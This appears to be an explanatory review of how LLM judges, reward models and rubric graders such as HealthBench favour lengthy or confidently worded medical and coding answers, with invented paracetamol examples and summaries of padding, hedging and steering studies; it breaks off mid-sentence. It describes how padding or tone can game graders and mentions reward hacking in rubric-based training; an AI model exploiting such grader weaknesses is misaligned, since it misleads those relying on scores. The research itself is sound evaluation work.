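# Model judges and reward models that favour confident, lengthy answers in medicine and coding

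## How automated graders score medical answers and code

Developers now use language models to grade other models' medical answers and code, because few could pay experts to read thousands of submissions. The scores are used to rank systems on public leaderboards and to train later systems. If a grader bases its scores partly on length or confident wording, the error affects both the rankings and the later systems.

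In an invented example, a healthy adult with back pain asks how much paracetamol (acetaminophen) he can take in a day. One system replies in 40 words: "Probably no more than 4 grams in 24 hours, taken as 1 gram at least four hours apart. I am not sure that limit suits you if you drink heavily or have liver trouble, so please check with a pharmacist." The dose is right, and the reply contains two hedges (wording that signals uncertainty), "probably" and "I am not sure".

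A second system replies in 440 words, with no hedges. It tells him he can safely take 2 grams every six hours, or 8 grams a day, which is double the usual adult limit and can damage the liver. Most of the rest is true. The reply covers which cold remedies also contain the drug, what an overdose feels like and why heavy drinking adds to the danger, then repeats itself in a summary.

A pharmacist would choose the short answer in seconds. Automated graders must use other methods, and three kinds of grader are in common use.

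A model judge is an ordinary language model prompted to score answers. Given a question, an answer and some instructions, it usually produces a short explanation followed by a verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used such judges on clinical tasks. Some of the judges did pointwise grading, which means scoring one answer on its own, and others did pairwise grading, which means picking the better of two answers to the same question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints a well-known pairwise prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants. Its instructions are to consider accuracy, depth and level of detail, among other things, and to ignore the length of the answers. These instructions conflict slightly, since deeper and more detailed answers are usually longer.

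A reward model also starts from a language model, but its builders change it to output a single number instead of text. It takes in a question and one answer, and the number is its estimate of how good the answer is, given without explanation. Developers use the number to pick the best of several answers, or as the reward for a policy, which is the model they are training by reinforcement learning.

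A rubric grader is a model judge that reads the conversation, the answer and a written requirement, such as "warns about liver disease", and decides yes or no whether the answer meets the requirement. Each requirement has a weight, and simple arithmetic turns the weighted verdicts into a score.

All three can also grade code. If asked for a function that finds the median of a list, one system may return four plain lines that work, while another returns sixty, with comments about robustness and a bug that appears whenever the list has an even number of entries. Model judges and reward models read both answers as text and don't run the code unless somebody has built in that step.

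### From reward to preference

Reward models learn from comparisons. Labellers read two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer, and training then pushes the model to give that answer the higher number. The usual link between the numbers and the preferences is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answer A has reward $r_A$ and answer B has reward $r_B$, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

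$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The predicted probability that a labeller prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the labeller's actual choice.

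This procedure trains the model only on which answer in each pair the labeller preferred, not on whether either answer is correct. If labellers lean towards longer or more confident answers, a model that rewards length or confidence will fit their choices better than one that does not. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

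The paracetamol answers show how the arithmetic can go astray. Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that a reward model's output equals the quality of the answer plus a slope times its length:

$$r = q + 0.005 \times (\text{number of words})$$

We assign the short answer a quality of 2.0 and the long one 0.5, because of the dose. The short answer's reward is 2.0 + 0.005 × 40 = 2.2. Assuming that padding adds nothing of value, the long answer's reward depends on how much of it the writer adds.

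| Words in the wrong answer | Its reward | Probability that it beats the short, correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1.2 | 27% |
| 240 | 1.7 | 38% |
| 340 | 2.2 | 50% |
| 440 | 2.7 | 62% |

The short answer leads by 1.5 on quality and each extra word adds 0.005 to the score, so the dangerous answer ties at 300 extra words and scores higher beyond that. If confident wording also earned the dangerous answer 0.5, it would need only 200 extra words to tie. If neither length nor confidence affected the score, the short answer would win 82% of the time.

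No real reward model contains a formula this simple, and a straight line is surely wrong for very long answers. The example still shows why a small slope can matter. An extra 0.005 points per word looks negligible, but adding words is easier than getting a dose right.

### Rubric scoring in HealthBench

Rubrics are supposed to make it harder for confident, lengthy answers to earn undeserved points, because the grader has to find specific content before it awards any. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Liu and Liu (2025), in *Dissecting HealthBench*, report that it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, the work of 262 physicians in 60 countries. They also note that most of the conversations are synthetic and may lack the odd phrasing and sudden changes of topic of real patients.

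Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply. A grader then checks the reply against that conversation's list of criteria, each worth between -10 and +10 points. Negative points attach to things a reply should not do. In Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public implementation of the benchmark, the grader receives the conversation and one criterion at a time, so scoring a single reply can take 10 to 20 separate calls. The score for the reply is then

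$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met, including negative ones}}{\text{sum of all the positive points on offer}}$$

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who work for a company that sells a medical assistant, go through a case from the benchmark's hard subset in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. A clinician writes that a haemophilia patient is still bleeding into a joint, with falling blood pressure, after treatment. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for specific dosing of the clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. The company's assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never said to call anyone, so it scored -3 points out of a possible 25, or -0.12.

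A single reply can therefore score below zero. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official protocol clips only the average over all conversations to between 0 and 1. Ravichandran and colleagues' pseudocode clips each reply's score, which would give a useless answer and a harmful one the same score of zero.

An invented rubric for the paracetamol question shows what this kind of scoring gets right and where it depends on who wrote the rubric.

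| Invented criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the 4-gram daily limit | +8 | 8 | 0 |
| Says how far apart to space the doses | +4 | 4 | 4 |
| Warns about heavy drinking or liver disease | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Names other products that contain the drug | +6 | 0 | 6 |
| Describes the signs of an overdose | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| Recommends more than 4 grams a day | -10 | 0 | -10 |
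| Score out of 28 | | 17 (0.61) | 10 (0.36) |

The correct answer wins by a wide margin only because the rubric's writer included the last criterion. Without it, the long answer scores 20 out of 28, or 0.71, and comes first. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese clinical benchmark, calls HealthBench's scoring "compensatory", meaning that points for good content can make up for an error elsewhere. Other designs prevent this. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), any safety-critical error sets the score for the whole item to zero, however much else the answer covers.

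According to Inspect Evals, 39% of HealthBench's criteria assess completeness, 33% accuracy and 8% communication quality. That mix will tend to favour answers that cover many points. This is partly deliberate, since a good answer shouldn't leave out a vital warning.

HealthBench Professional (2026) applies the same kind of rubric to 525 conversations, selected from 15,079, that physicians wrote while testing a chat assistant for clinicians. About a third of the 525 were deliberate attempts to make the assistant fail. The paper also defines a length-adjusted version of the score.

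Scores on either benchmark also depend on the grader. In *KMed-31B Technical Report*, Heo, Han and colleagues (2026) graded with GPT-5-mini, whereas the original reports used GPT-4.1 for HealthBench and GPT-5.4 for HealthBench Professional. They warn that their scores are not directly comparable with the published ones. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) tested their company's medical system on all 525 conversations. GPT-5.4 scored the answers 0.627 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same answers 0.659, though a length penalty may account for part of that gap.

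### When a preference counts as a bias

A grader has length bias if changing an answer's length changes its score while the answer's correctness and useful content stay the same. It has confidence bias if changing how sure an answer sounds changes its score while the answer's correctness stays the same. Both are causal claims, so a chart showing that longer answers get higher scores cannot establish either.

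A grader with no length bias can still give longer answers higher scores on average. If 300-word answers to some set of questions are right 70% of the time and 100-word answers 50% of the time, a perfect grader that gives one point for a right answer and ignores everything else would average 0.7 on the long answers and 0.5 on the short ones. Conversely, if weaker systems pad their answers, a grader with a length bias might show no correlation between length and score, because the extra words make up for the lower quality. The same problem arises with confidence, because a system that hedges mainly when it is wrong will produce hedged answers that deserve their low scores.

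Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, set out this difficulty for reward models in general. Their example is sentiment. If the negative texts in a dataset also happen to contain more typos, comparing average rewards for positive and negative texts partly measures the effect of typos. What they want instead is the average change in reward when one attribute of an answer changes and everything else stays put:

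$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_0)\,]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $R$ is the reward, and $y_1$ and $y_0$ are versions of the same answer with and without the attribute.

Such pairs rarely exist, so researchers have to make them. A language model can rewrite an answer to change one attribute, but it tends to fix typos and tidy the formatting too. Reber and colleagues therefore use a model to change the attribute and then change it back, and they compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites include the tidying, so its effect should cancel out.

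This works if the side effects are the same in both directions and add to the reward independently of the attribute under study. The first condition looks hard to meet for length, because a model may add claims when it expands an answer and drop an important caveat when it shortens one.

The definitions are harder to apply in medicine. Heo and colleagues observe that longer responses tend to meet more rubric criteria, but the extra text could be padding that happens to match a criterion or a warning the patient needed. Hedging is also sometimes part of the right answer. In another of Ravichandran and colleagues' cases, a user demands a final cause for a headache and refuses to give more information, and the rubric awards 5 points for appropriate hedging. A grader is right to mark down a diagnosis there for being confident.

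These biases would do less harm if graders could always check the claims. In the paracetamol case, a grader that cannot tell that 8 grams is too much can compare only the surrounding detail, length and tone, all of which may favour the wrong answer. Li and colleagues list overvaluing fluent but weak reasoning among the known faults of model judges. They add that judges may share failure modes with the models they evaluate. If so, a grader is most likely to miss the errors that the answering model makes.

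Code can often be graded without relying on a model's judgement. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test suite can verify a program, while open-ended medical questions offer no such simple signal. The median function with the bug fails on the first list of four numbers, regardless of its comments. This protection extends only to behaviour that somebody has written a test for.

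Without tests, the quality of the grader matters a great deal. Mahmoud and colleagues had several models apply rubrics to answers to 1,000 medical prompts, and compared their verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models. GPT-5 agreed with the panel on 92.6% of verdicts, the cheaper GPT-4o-mini on 82.9%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, on 61.9%. Nearly all of Qwen's errors were too lenient. It credited a criterion that the panel rejected in 37.1% of verdicts, and did the reverse in 1.0%. The panel can also be wrong, although its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. GPT-4o-mini is still the default grader in Inspect Evals, whose developers tried three small models and found no statistically significant difference in how well they matched physicians.

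Checking graders against physicians is slow and expensive, so it covers only part of what the graders do. HealthBench includes 60,896 physician grades for this purpose, but they cover only 34 consensus criteria that recur across conversations, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI-written search summaries. Of the 41,180 criteria in that paper's sample, 35,028 (85%) each applied to only one conversation. The safe daily dose of a particular drug would normally be one of these conversation-specific criteria, so the physician grades do not test whether a grader judges it correctly.

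## Why some model judges favour longer answers

Researchers can test a judge for length bias without a physician by changing an answer's length and seeing whether the verdict changes, but it is hard to change the length without changing anything else.

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wachi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test by Zheng and colleagues, who created MT-Bench and lengthened list answers by repeating the items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the repetitive list higher more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 less than 10%. Saito and colleagues instead compared judges with people, using a dataset of human choices. GPT-4 disagreed with the human labellers 33 percentage points more often when they had chosen the shorter answer than when they had chosen the longer one. For GPT-3.5 the gap was 43 points. The labellers also tended to prefer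 longer answers, so the models may have learned this preference from people.

### How to isolate length

The most direct way to test whether a judge favours length itself is to pad an answer. A writer, usually another language model, adds sentences that only repeat what the answer already contains, and the judge chooses between the original and the padded version. A judge that often picks the padded version is rewarding words that add no information.

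Rewriting an answer can also distort this test through the side effects that Reber and colleagues tried to cancel out. Formatting alone can change a verdict. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that four of five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose. Two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time.

Some tests pad one of two different answers, and which one they pad affects which bias they can detect. Padding the worse answer reveals judges that reward padding, because they switch to that answer, but not judges that punish it, because they still choose the better answer. Padding the better answer reveals only judges that punish padding. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) therefore padded each answer in turn in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*.

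In a truncation test, the researcher cuts off a large part of a complete answer and checks whether the judge prefers the full version. A judge that fails either overlooks omissions or favours brevity too much. Passing proves little by itself, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would also pass. But a judge that passes and also doesn't reward padding is probably responding to content.

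Human ratings provide another check. If people rate a long and a short answer as equally good and the judge still picks the long one, the judge has a preference that people do not share. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used human raters to confirm that its rewrites left the quality of the answers unchanged. However, raters also favour longer answers, and they can miss errors. People who did not know the paracetamol limit might well prefer the 8-gram answer, and a judge that agreed with them would look unbiased.

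### When a longer answer deserves to win

Outside these experiments, longer answers usually do contain more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate the two by splitting the quality of an answer into two parts. Desirability, $D$, is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and not on length. Information mass, $H$, is the amount of information in the answer, and it normally rises with length. They assume that the quality the judge perceives in an answer $z$ to a question $x$ is proportional to the sum:

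$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

A model's win rate is then the share of questions on which its answer has a higher $Q$ than the answer from a fixed baseline model:

$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{Q(z_{\text{model}} \mid x) > Q(z_{\text{baseline}} \mid x)\}\big]$$

Hu and colleagues measure information mass as conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the answer is given the question. Repeating a sentence adds almost no information mass.

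In one test, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 answered the 805 questions of AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, under various instructions. The same model then judged each set of answers against its own ordinary ones, so a win rate of 50% meant no difference. Pasting an answer three times added no information and pushed the win rate below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also fell below 50%. Concise answers lost to the ordinary ones, and detailed answers beat them. This judge apparently rewarded longer answers only when the extra words added relevant information.

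People responded similarly when Hu and colleagues asked them to compare the same answers. The concise answers beat the ordinary ones 10.8% of the time when people judged and 16.0% when GPT-4 did, while the detailed answers beat the ordinary ones 61.6% of the time with people and 65.8% with GPT-4. The win rate for detailed answers was therefore 51 points higher than for concise ones with people and 50 points higher with GPT-4, so on these figures GPT-4 preferred detail no more strongly than the human raters did. There were exceptions, such as a question about whether a tweet was offensive, where GPT-4 chose a rambling answer of more than 500 words over a much shorter one that people preferred.

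A prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70% with the model judge and to 67% with human judges, although GPT-4 was no more capable than before. Rankings based on such win rates therefore partly measure how much detail a model gives by default, and AlpacaEval's length-controlled score tries to correct for this. All ten reward models that Hu and colleagues tested also scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest.

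The formula is best read as a way to sort cases, because it adds a probability to an entropy and Hu and colleagues do not estimate how much weight a judge gives to each. Another limitation, which they acknowledge, is that GPT-4 was both the judge and the source of the baseline.

Still, the split helps to decide when a preference for length is legitimate. If someone adds a sentence to the short paracetamol answer naming cold remedies that contain the drug, a higher score is fair because the information is new and useful. If they add a summary of the answer instead, a higher score is due to length bias.

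The long answer with the 8-gram dose is harder to classify. Its information mass is high, and a judge that hasn't learned the dose limit has no basis for giving it a low $D$. Such a judge might choose the wrong answer and still pass every padding test, so these tests can miss one of the main ways a long answer is preferred to a correct one.

### Judges that reward padding and judges that punish it

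Soumik ran padding and truncation tests on five judges between April and June 2025. The padding test used 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual topics and following instructions. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version, averaging 178 words, that was meant to contain no new facts. In the truncation test, the judges compared 25 complete answers of about 485 words each with copies cut to about 182 words.

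Soumik's padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. A judge that always chose the longer answer would score +1, and one that called every pair a tie would score 0. The judges worked with several prompts. One asked only for a verdict with reasons, another required step-by-step analysis first, and a third combined that analysis with scores on five criteria, with each pair shown in both orders.

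| Judge | Padding score, simple prompt | Padding score, step-by-step analysis | Padding score, analysis plus criteria | Chose the complete answer, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | -0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | -0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

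With the simple prompt, Llama and both Gemini models favoured the longer answer, Claude leaned towards the shorter one and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When one answer in a pair was truncated, all five usually chose the complete one. Claude and GPT-4o could therefore distinguish a more complete answer from one that was only longer, at least when the difference was this large.

The samples are small. Claude's score of -0.12 means the shorter answer won only six more of the 50 pairs than the longer one. If Claude called no ties, the split was 28 to 22, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. The scores for Llama and Gemini Pro are much harder to explain by chance.

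The padding also failed in 16 of the 50 pairs, where the supposedly expanded answer was shorter than the original. A judge that chose the longer answer in those pairs was therefore choosing the unpadded one. Soumik's first analysis used each answer's position instead of its actual length, but the table shows the corrected scores. One of the paper's summary claims, that all five judges prefer conciseness, still contradicts those scores.

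The prompt can make a judge favour longer answers more. Step-by-step analysis moved GPT-4o from roughly neutral to +0.26, and the combined prompt turned Claude's score positive. The five criteria included completeness and depth of reasoning, and a longer answer can look stronger on both. But the combined prompt also brought Claude closer to human verdicts on MT-Bench, raising agreement from 58% to 69.5%. Llama and Gemini Flash also agreed more with people while rewarding padding more. Better agreement with human preferences is therefore not evidence that a judge has less length bias.

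Reasoning before giving a verdict helped in a different experiment. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, padded the rejected answer in pairs where the right answer could be verified. Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, had a consistency score of 73.9 when it gave its verdict directly and 83.5 when it reasoned first. The results may differ from Soumik's because reasoning gives a judge a chance to find the error when one answer is wrong, but not when both answers say the same thing.

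In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues compared seven ordinary model judges, two from 2024 and five from 2026, with eight typed decision models, a type of judge that had only recently appeared. A typed decision model takes a question with a fixed set of allowed answers and returns a probability for each. It does this in a single pass without writing an explanation, so it costs far less to run than an ordinary judge.

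The padding tests used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer and more coherent than the other. GPT-4-Turbo padded the worse answer in one test and the better answer in the other. Every judge had instructions to ignore length. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each judge chose the padded answer.

| Judge | Padding on the worse answer | Padding on the better answer |
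|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024 group) | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o (2024 group) | +2 | -4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | -4 | -19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | -1 | -18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | -1 | -12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | -2 | -11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | -1 | -10 |
| Typed decision models, median | 0 | -4 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo chose an answer more often when it was padded, whether it was the better or the worse one. All five judges from 2026 chose an answer less often when it was padded, even when instructed to ignore length. A test that padded only the worse answer would have missed almost all of this effect, because these judges already rejected that answer at least 94% of the time.

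Lukassen and colleagues count the penalty for padding as a bias, and it does fit the definition of length bias, except that it works against longer answers. It is less certain that the penalty is a mistake, because clarity was the main difference between the two answers and padding makes a clear answer less clear. They did not ask human raters whether the padded version was still the better one. Both answers were correct, so the test also does not show how these judges would treat a padded answer that is wrong.

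The effect of padding varied more in direction among the typed decision models. Liquid AI's D1 chose the better answer 14 points less often after padding, while Cloudflare's Clef Flash chose it 5 points more often. Perplexity Decider and Clef, both built on Qwen3.8-27B, chose it 1 and 6 points less often, compared with 10 points less often for Qwen itself. Adapting a model to produce typed decisions can apparently change how it responds to length.

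Counting changed verdicts also misses part of the effect of padding. For the typed decision model Jev, padding the better answer changed 9 in 100 verdicts but lowered the probability Jev assigned to that answer by 0.16 on average. A training reward based on that probability would include the shift even where the verdict stayed the same.

These two studies show that it is risky to infer a judge's length preference from its model family. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured padded answers in Soumik's test, while Gemini 3.8 Flash penalised them in the later one. The tests differ too much to say whether the newer model or the different design explains the reversal. Developers need to measure the direction of length bias with the exact model version and prompt they plan to use, on the kind of answer the judge will grade, since clinical graders may respond to length differently again.

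### Length and other cues in the hidden states

Padding tests measure a judge's scores without examining its internal workings. Xu and colleagues looked inside some judges to see what changes when an irrelevant cue moves a score. They took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and had seven judges score the answers from 1 to 10. They then altered each answer using seven kinds of cue meant to leave its factual content unchanged. These included length, tone, academic citations and a claim about what earlier reviewers thought. Each cue had one version expected to raise the score and another expected to lower it.

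In the favourable version of the length cue, a language model added a few explanatory or transitional phrases. This raised the scores from Llama-3.1-8B by about 0.16 points on average, while the unfavourable version lowered them by 0.60. Every judge showed this imbalance when scores were averaged over the cues. Unfavourable versions lowered scores by 0.36 to 0.94 points, depending on the judge, and favourable versions never raised them by more than 0.25.

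As a language model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, that the next layer takes as input. Xu and colleagues recorded the hidden states of three open models at the last token before the score, and compared those for the original answer with those for the altered one. They estimated the direction of this shift from answers whose scores had clearly changed. Each type of cue shifted the hidden state in its own set of directions, about three to five in a late layer of Llama. The types were hard to tell apart in early layers but distinct in later ones.

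A shift that accompanies a biased score need not cause it, so Xu and colleagues changed the hidden states directly, a technique known as steering. They left the text alone and added a multiple of the direction $v$ to the hidden state $h$ at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ made the judge score an unaltered answer as if it contained the cue, and a negative $\alpha$ returned an altered answer to roughly its original score. Random directions of the same size had far less effect. A direction taken from a different type of cue had about half the effect of the matching one, which suggests that the biases overlap but do not share a single mechanism.

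This is good evidence that such directions can control scores, but weaker evidence about what causes length bias. Xu and colleagues steered only three of the seven types, all in their unfavourable versions, so the result may not carry over to a judge that rewards length. They also say that a cue may affect the score through routes other than the direction. The experiment also does not explain why training led some judges to favour padding and others to penalise it.

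Xu and colleagues trained a simple linear predictor on the judge's hidden states to spot answers that the judge was about to mark down because of a cue. When given one unfairly scored answer and one fairly scored answer from three benchmarks not used in training, it could tell which was which 82% of the time. A language model that read only the text did so about 63% of the time. The method needs access to the hidden states, so users of a closed commercial judge cannot apply it themselves.

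## How model judges treat confident and hedged wording

Confidence bias is easier to isolate than length bias, because a few words can change how sure an answer sounds while barely changing its length. A researcher takes an answer that people have already checked, adds a phrase of certainty or doubt, and shows each version to a judge. "The limit is 4 grams a day" becomes "I am certain the limit is 4 grams a day" or "I'm not sure, but the limit is 4 grams a day". All three versions give the same dose, so a judge asked only whether the dose is right should give each the same verdict. The researcher then counts how many verdicts change and in which direction.

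The EMBER benchmark, the most detailed of these tests, found a more complicated pattern than the common summary that judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) repeats that summary.

### EMBER

In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) took the 20 confident phrases and 20 hedges that language models used most often. They had GPT-4o add these to existing answers, then checked the results by hand.

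In the single-answer test, judges graded 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had written to factual questions. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and the answer to be graded, and replied yes or no. The pairwise test used 823 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same instruction. The judge saw the instruction and both answers, but no reference. Each answer could be plain, assured or hedged, which gives nine combinations, and each judge saw every pair in both orders.

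The five judges were in wide use in 2024, and newer models have since surpassed all of them. The first three columns of figures show how often each judge accepted the 844 GPT-4 answers that people had marked correct. The last three show how often each judge chose the right answer over a plainly worded wrong one.

| Judge | Accepted, plain (%) | Accepted, assured (%) | Accepted, hedged (%) | Won, plain (%) | Won, assured (%) | Won, hedged (%) |
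|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 77.0 | 67.4 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 83.3 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 70.4 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 89.8 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 88.3 |

Every judge rated correct answers most favourably when they were plain, slightly less so when they were assured and least when they were hedged. Lee and colleagues describe GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that favoured assured or hedged answers in the single-answer test, but their main table swaps its results for correct and incorrect answers. The figures above are based on their separate results for each dataset, where GPT-4 Turbo fits the pattern.

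The main measure, the verdict switch rate, counts changes in both directions. Hedging GPT-4's correct answers changed 19.8% of GPT-4o's verdicts, nearly all from correct to incorrect. For the Bing chatbot's correct answers, the rate was 9.0%. Hedging also made some judges look better at catching errors. Llama-3-8B rejected 47% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were plain and 87% when they were hedged, but it also rejected about half of the correct answers that were hedged.

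In the pairwise test, Llama-3-8B chose a plain wrong answer over a hedged right one 53% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 12% of the time. Hedging doesn't account for all of these errors, since GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 7% of the time when both were plain. Hedging the right answer raised the error rate by about 5 percentage points with GPT-4o and 30 with Llama-3-8B.

Assured wording did not make GPT-4o more likely to choose a wrong answer. It chose a plainly worded right answer 95.1% of the time when the wrong answer was assured, compared with 93.3% when both were plain. It chose a hedged right answer 90.3% of the time against an assured wrong answer and 88.3% against a plain one. These judges favoured plain wording over both assured and hedged wording.

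Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges are more robust. That holds fairly well in the pairwise test, but in the single-answer test GPT-4o penalised hedges far more than GPT-4 Turbo or Llama-3-70B did. They also tried to reduce the penalty by prompting. Asking Llama-3-70B to reason step by step cut it from 16.5 points to 7.7 in pairwise choices, but raised it from 3.0 to 13.6 when the model graded GPT-4's correct answers singly. Warning the judge that such phrases might be deceptive made little difference in either test.

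The penalty for hedging was large enough to reverse the ranking of two models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to only GPT-4o's answers reduced its win rate to 22.8%.

The same wording barely affected human graders. Nine annotators, three for each version, graded 100 of the answers against the references. Their grades were correct 87.3% of the time for both plain and confident answers, and 87.0% for hedged ones. These figures pool right and wrong answers, so small shifts in opposite directions could cancel out, but a penalty as large as GPT-4o's would probably have shown up. The pairwise test was not repeated with people.

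### How faulty templates can create a bias

Some of EMBER's sentences are odd. In one of its published examples, five seconds is "very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds". In another, the answer begins with "I cannot provide a definitive answer" but then gives a definitive answer. "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "seems unlikely" and "I don't know" together make up about a fifth of the hedges. A judge could reasonably treat an answer containing one of these phrases as a denial or a refusal.

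In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) set out to extend EMBER's result to English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English. Their pilot had 80 items built from five questions, and they gave the judge, GPT-4o-mini, a reference answer. It accepted 19 of the 20 correct assertive answers (95%) but only 12 of the 20 correct hedged ones (60%).

A review of the errors found that some of the hedged sentences, especially in Hindi, were unnatural or ambiguous. A template puts the same wording around every answer, so a flaw in the hedged template affects every hedged answer and no assertive one. The effect of bad writing then looks like an effect of hedging. Adding more questions makes this worse, because the larger sample makes the false result look more reliable.

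The PolyJudge-Uncertain benchmark, built with rewritten templates and automatic checks, has 320 questions in four language varieties. Each has right and wrong answers in assertive and hedged wording, for a total of 5,120 items. When grading answers one at a time, GPT-4o-mini now accepted 99.84% of the correct assertive answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones. It made ten errors in total, seven of them on a question where the benchmark counted "Luna" as a wrong answer for the Moon.

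This is a convincing null result for simple hedges such as "I think" and "probably" on easy questions with a reference to check against. It doesn't refute EMBER, which used different judges and often stronger hedges. Because accuracy was near 100%, a small penalty would also be hard to detect. The final version had 64 times as many questions as the pilot, so the templates may not account for the whole change.

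A preference remained when the judge compared two answers, even though it could call a tie.

| Pair | Chose assertive | Chose hedged | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both answers wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer right, assertive answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

Datta and Baitalik call assertiveness a tie-breaker because it decided almost every comparison between two right answers but almost never led the judge to prefer a wrong answer to a right one. They used a single judge and prompt and had no human ratings. They also note that short factual questions may simply suit short, direct answers.

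### Why a judge might mark a hedge down

A judge may score a hedged answer lower because it penalises doubt, because the text is awkward, or because a committed answer is better where there is no reason for doubt. Only the first is clearly confidence bias. Tests that add overconfidence to clinical answers or assertive comments to code are ambiguous in the same way.

EMBER's assured versions offer a rough check on whether awkward wording explains the penalty for hedging, since GPT-4o inserted both kinds of phrase in the same way. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an assured phrase lowered acceptance of GPT-4's correct answers by 4.7 points and a hedge by 5.2, so clumsy insertion could explain nearly all of the penalty. For GPT-4o the figures were 1.5 and 19.0, so most of its penalty must come from the hedges themselves, including the ones that seem to withhold an answer. A better control would make the text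 equally clumsy without expressing certainty or doubt. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) uses a similar control in a study of social bias, disturbing spelling and punctuation while keeping every content word.

Whether a judge should doubt a hedged answer depends partly on what the judge can check. With a reliable reference, it can assess correctness without considering tone. Otherwise, it might reasonably treat hedging as evidence of error. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers, so a judge with no other information would do better to favour the unhedged answer.

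Wording is a weak predictor of errors. In the study, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so a judge that relies on tone will miss most errors. Wording scored only 0.56 as a predictor, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

In some tasks, it is unclear whether a preference for confident wording is a mistake. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models grading job interviews gave hedged answers an average score of 2.610 and confident ones 3.276. Every model tested showed this gap. However, interview questions have no answer key, and some employers may want candidates who take a definite position.

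### What credit a hedge deserves

One principled way to grade a hedge is the Brier score, which treats the wording as a stated probability and compares it with what turned out to be true. If an answer gives its claim probability $p$, and the outcome $o$ is 1 when the claim is right and 0 when it is wrong, the penalty is

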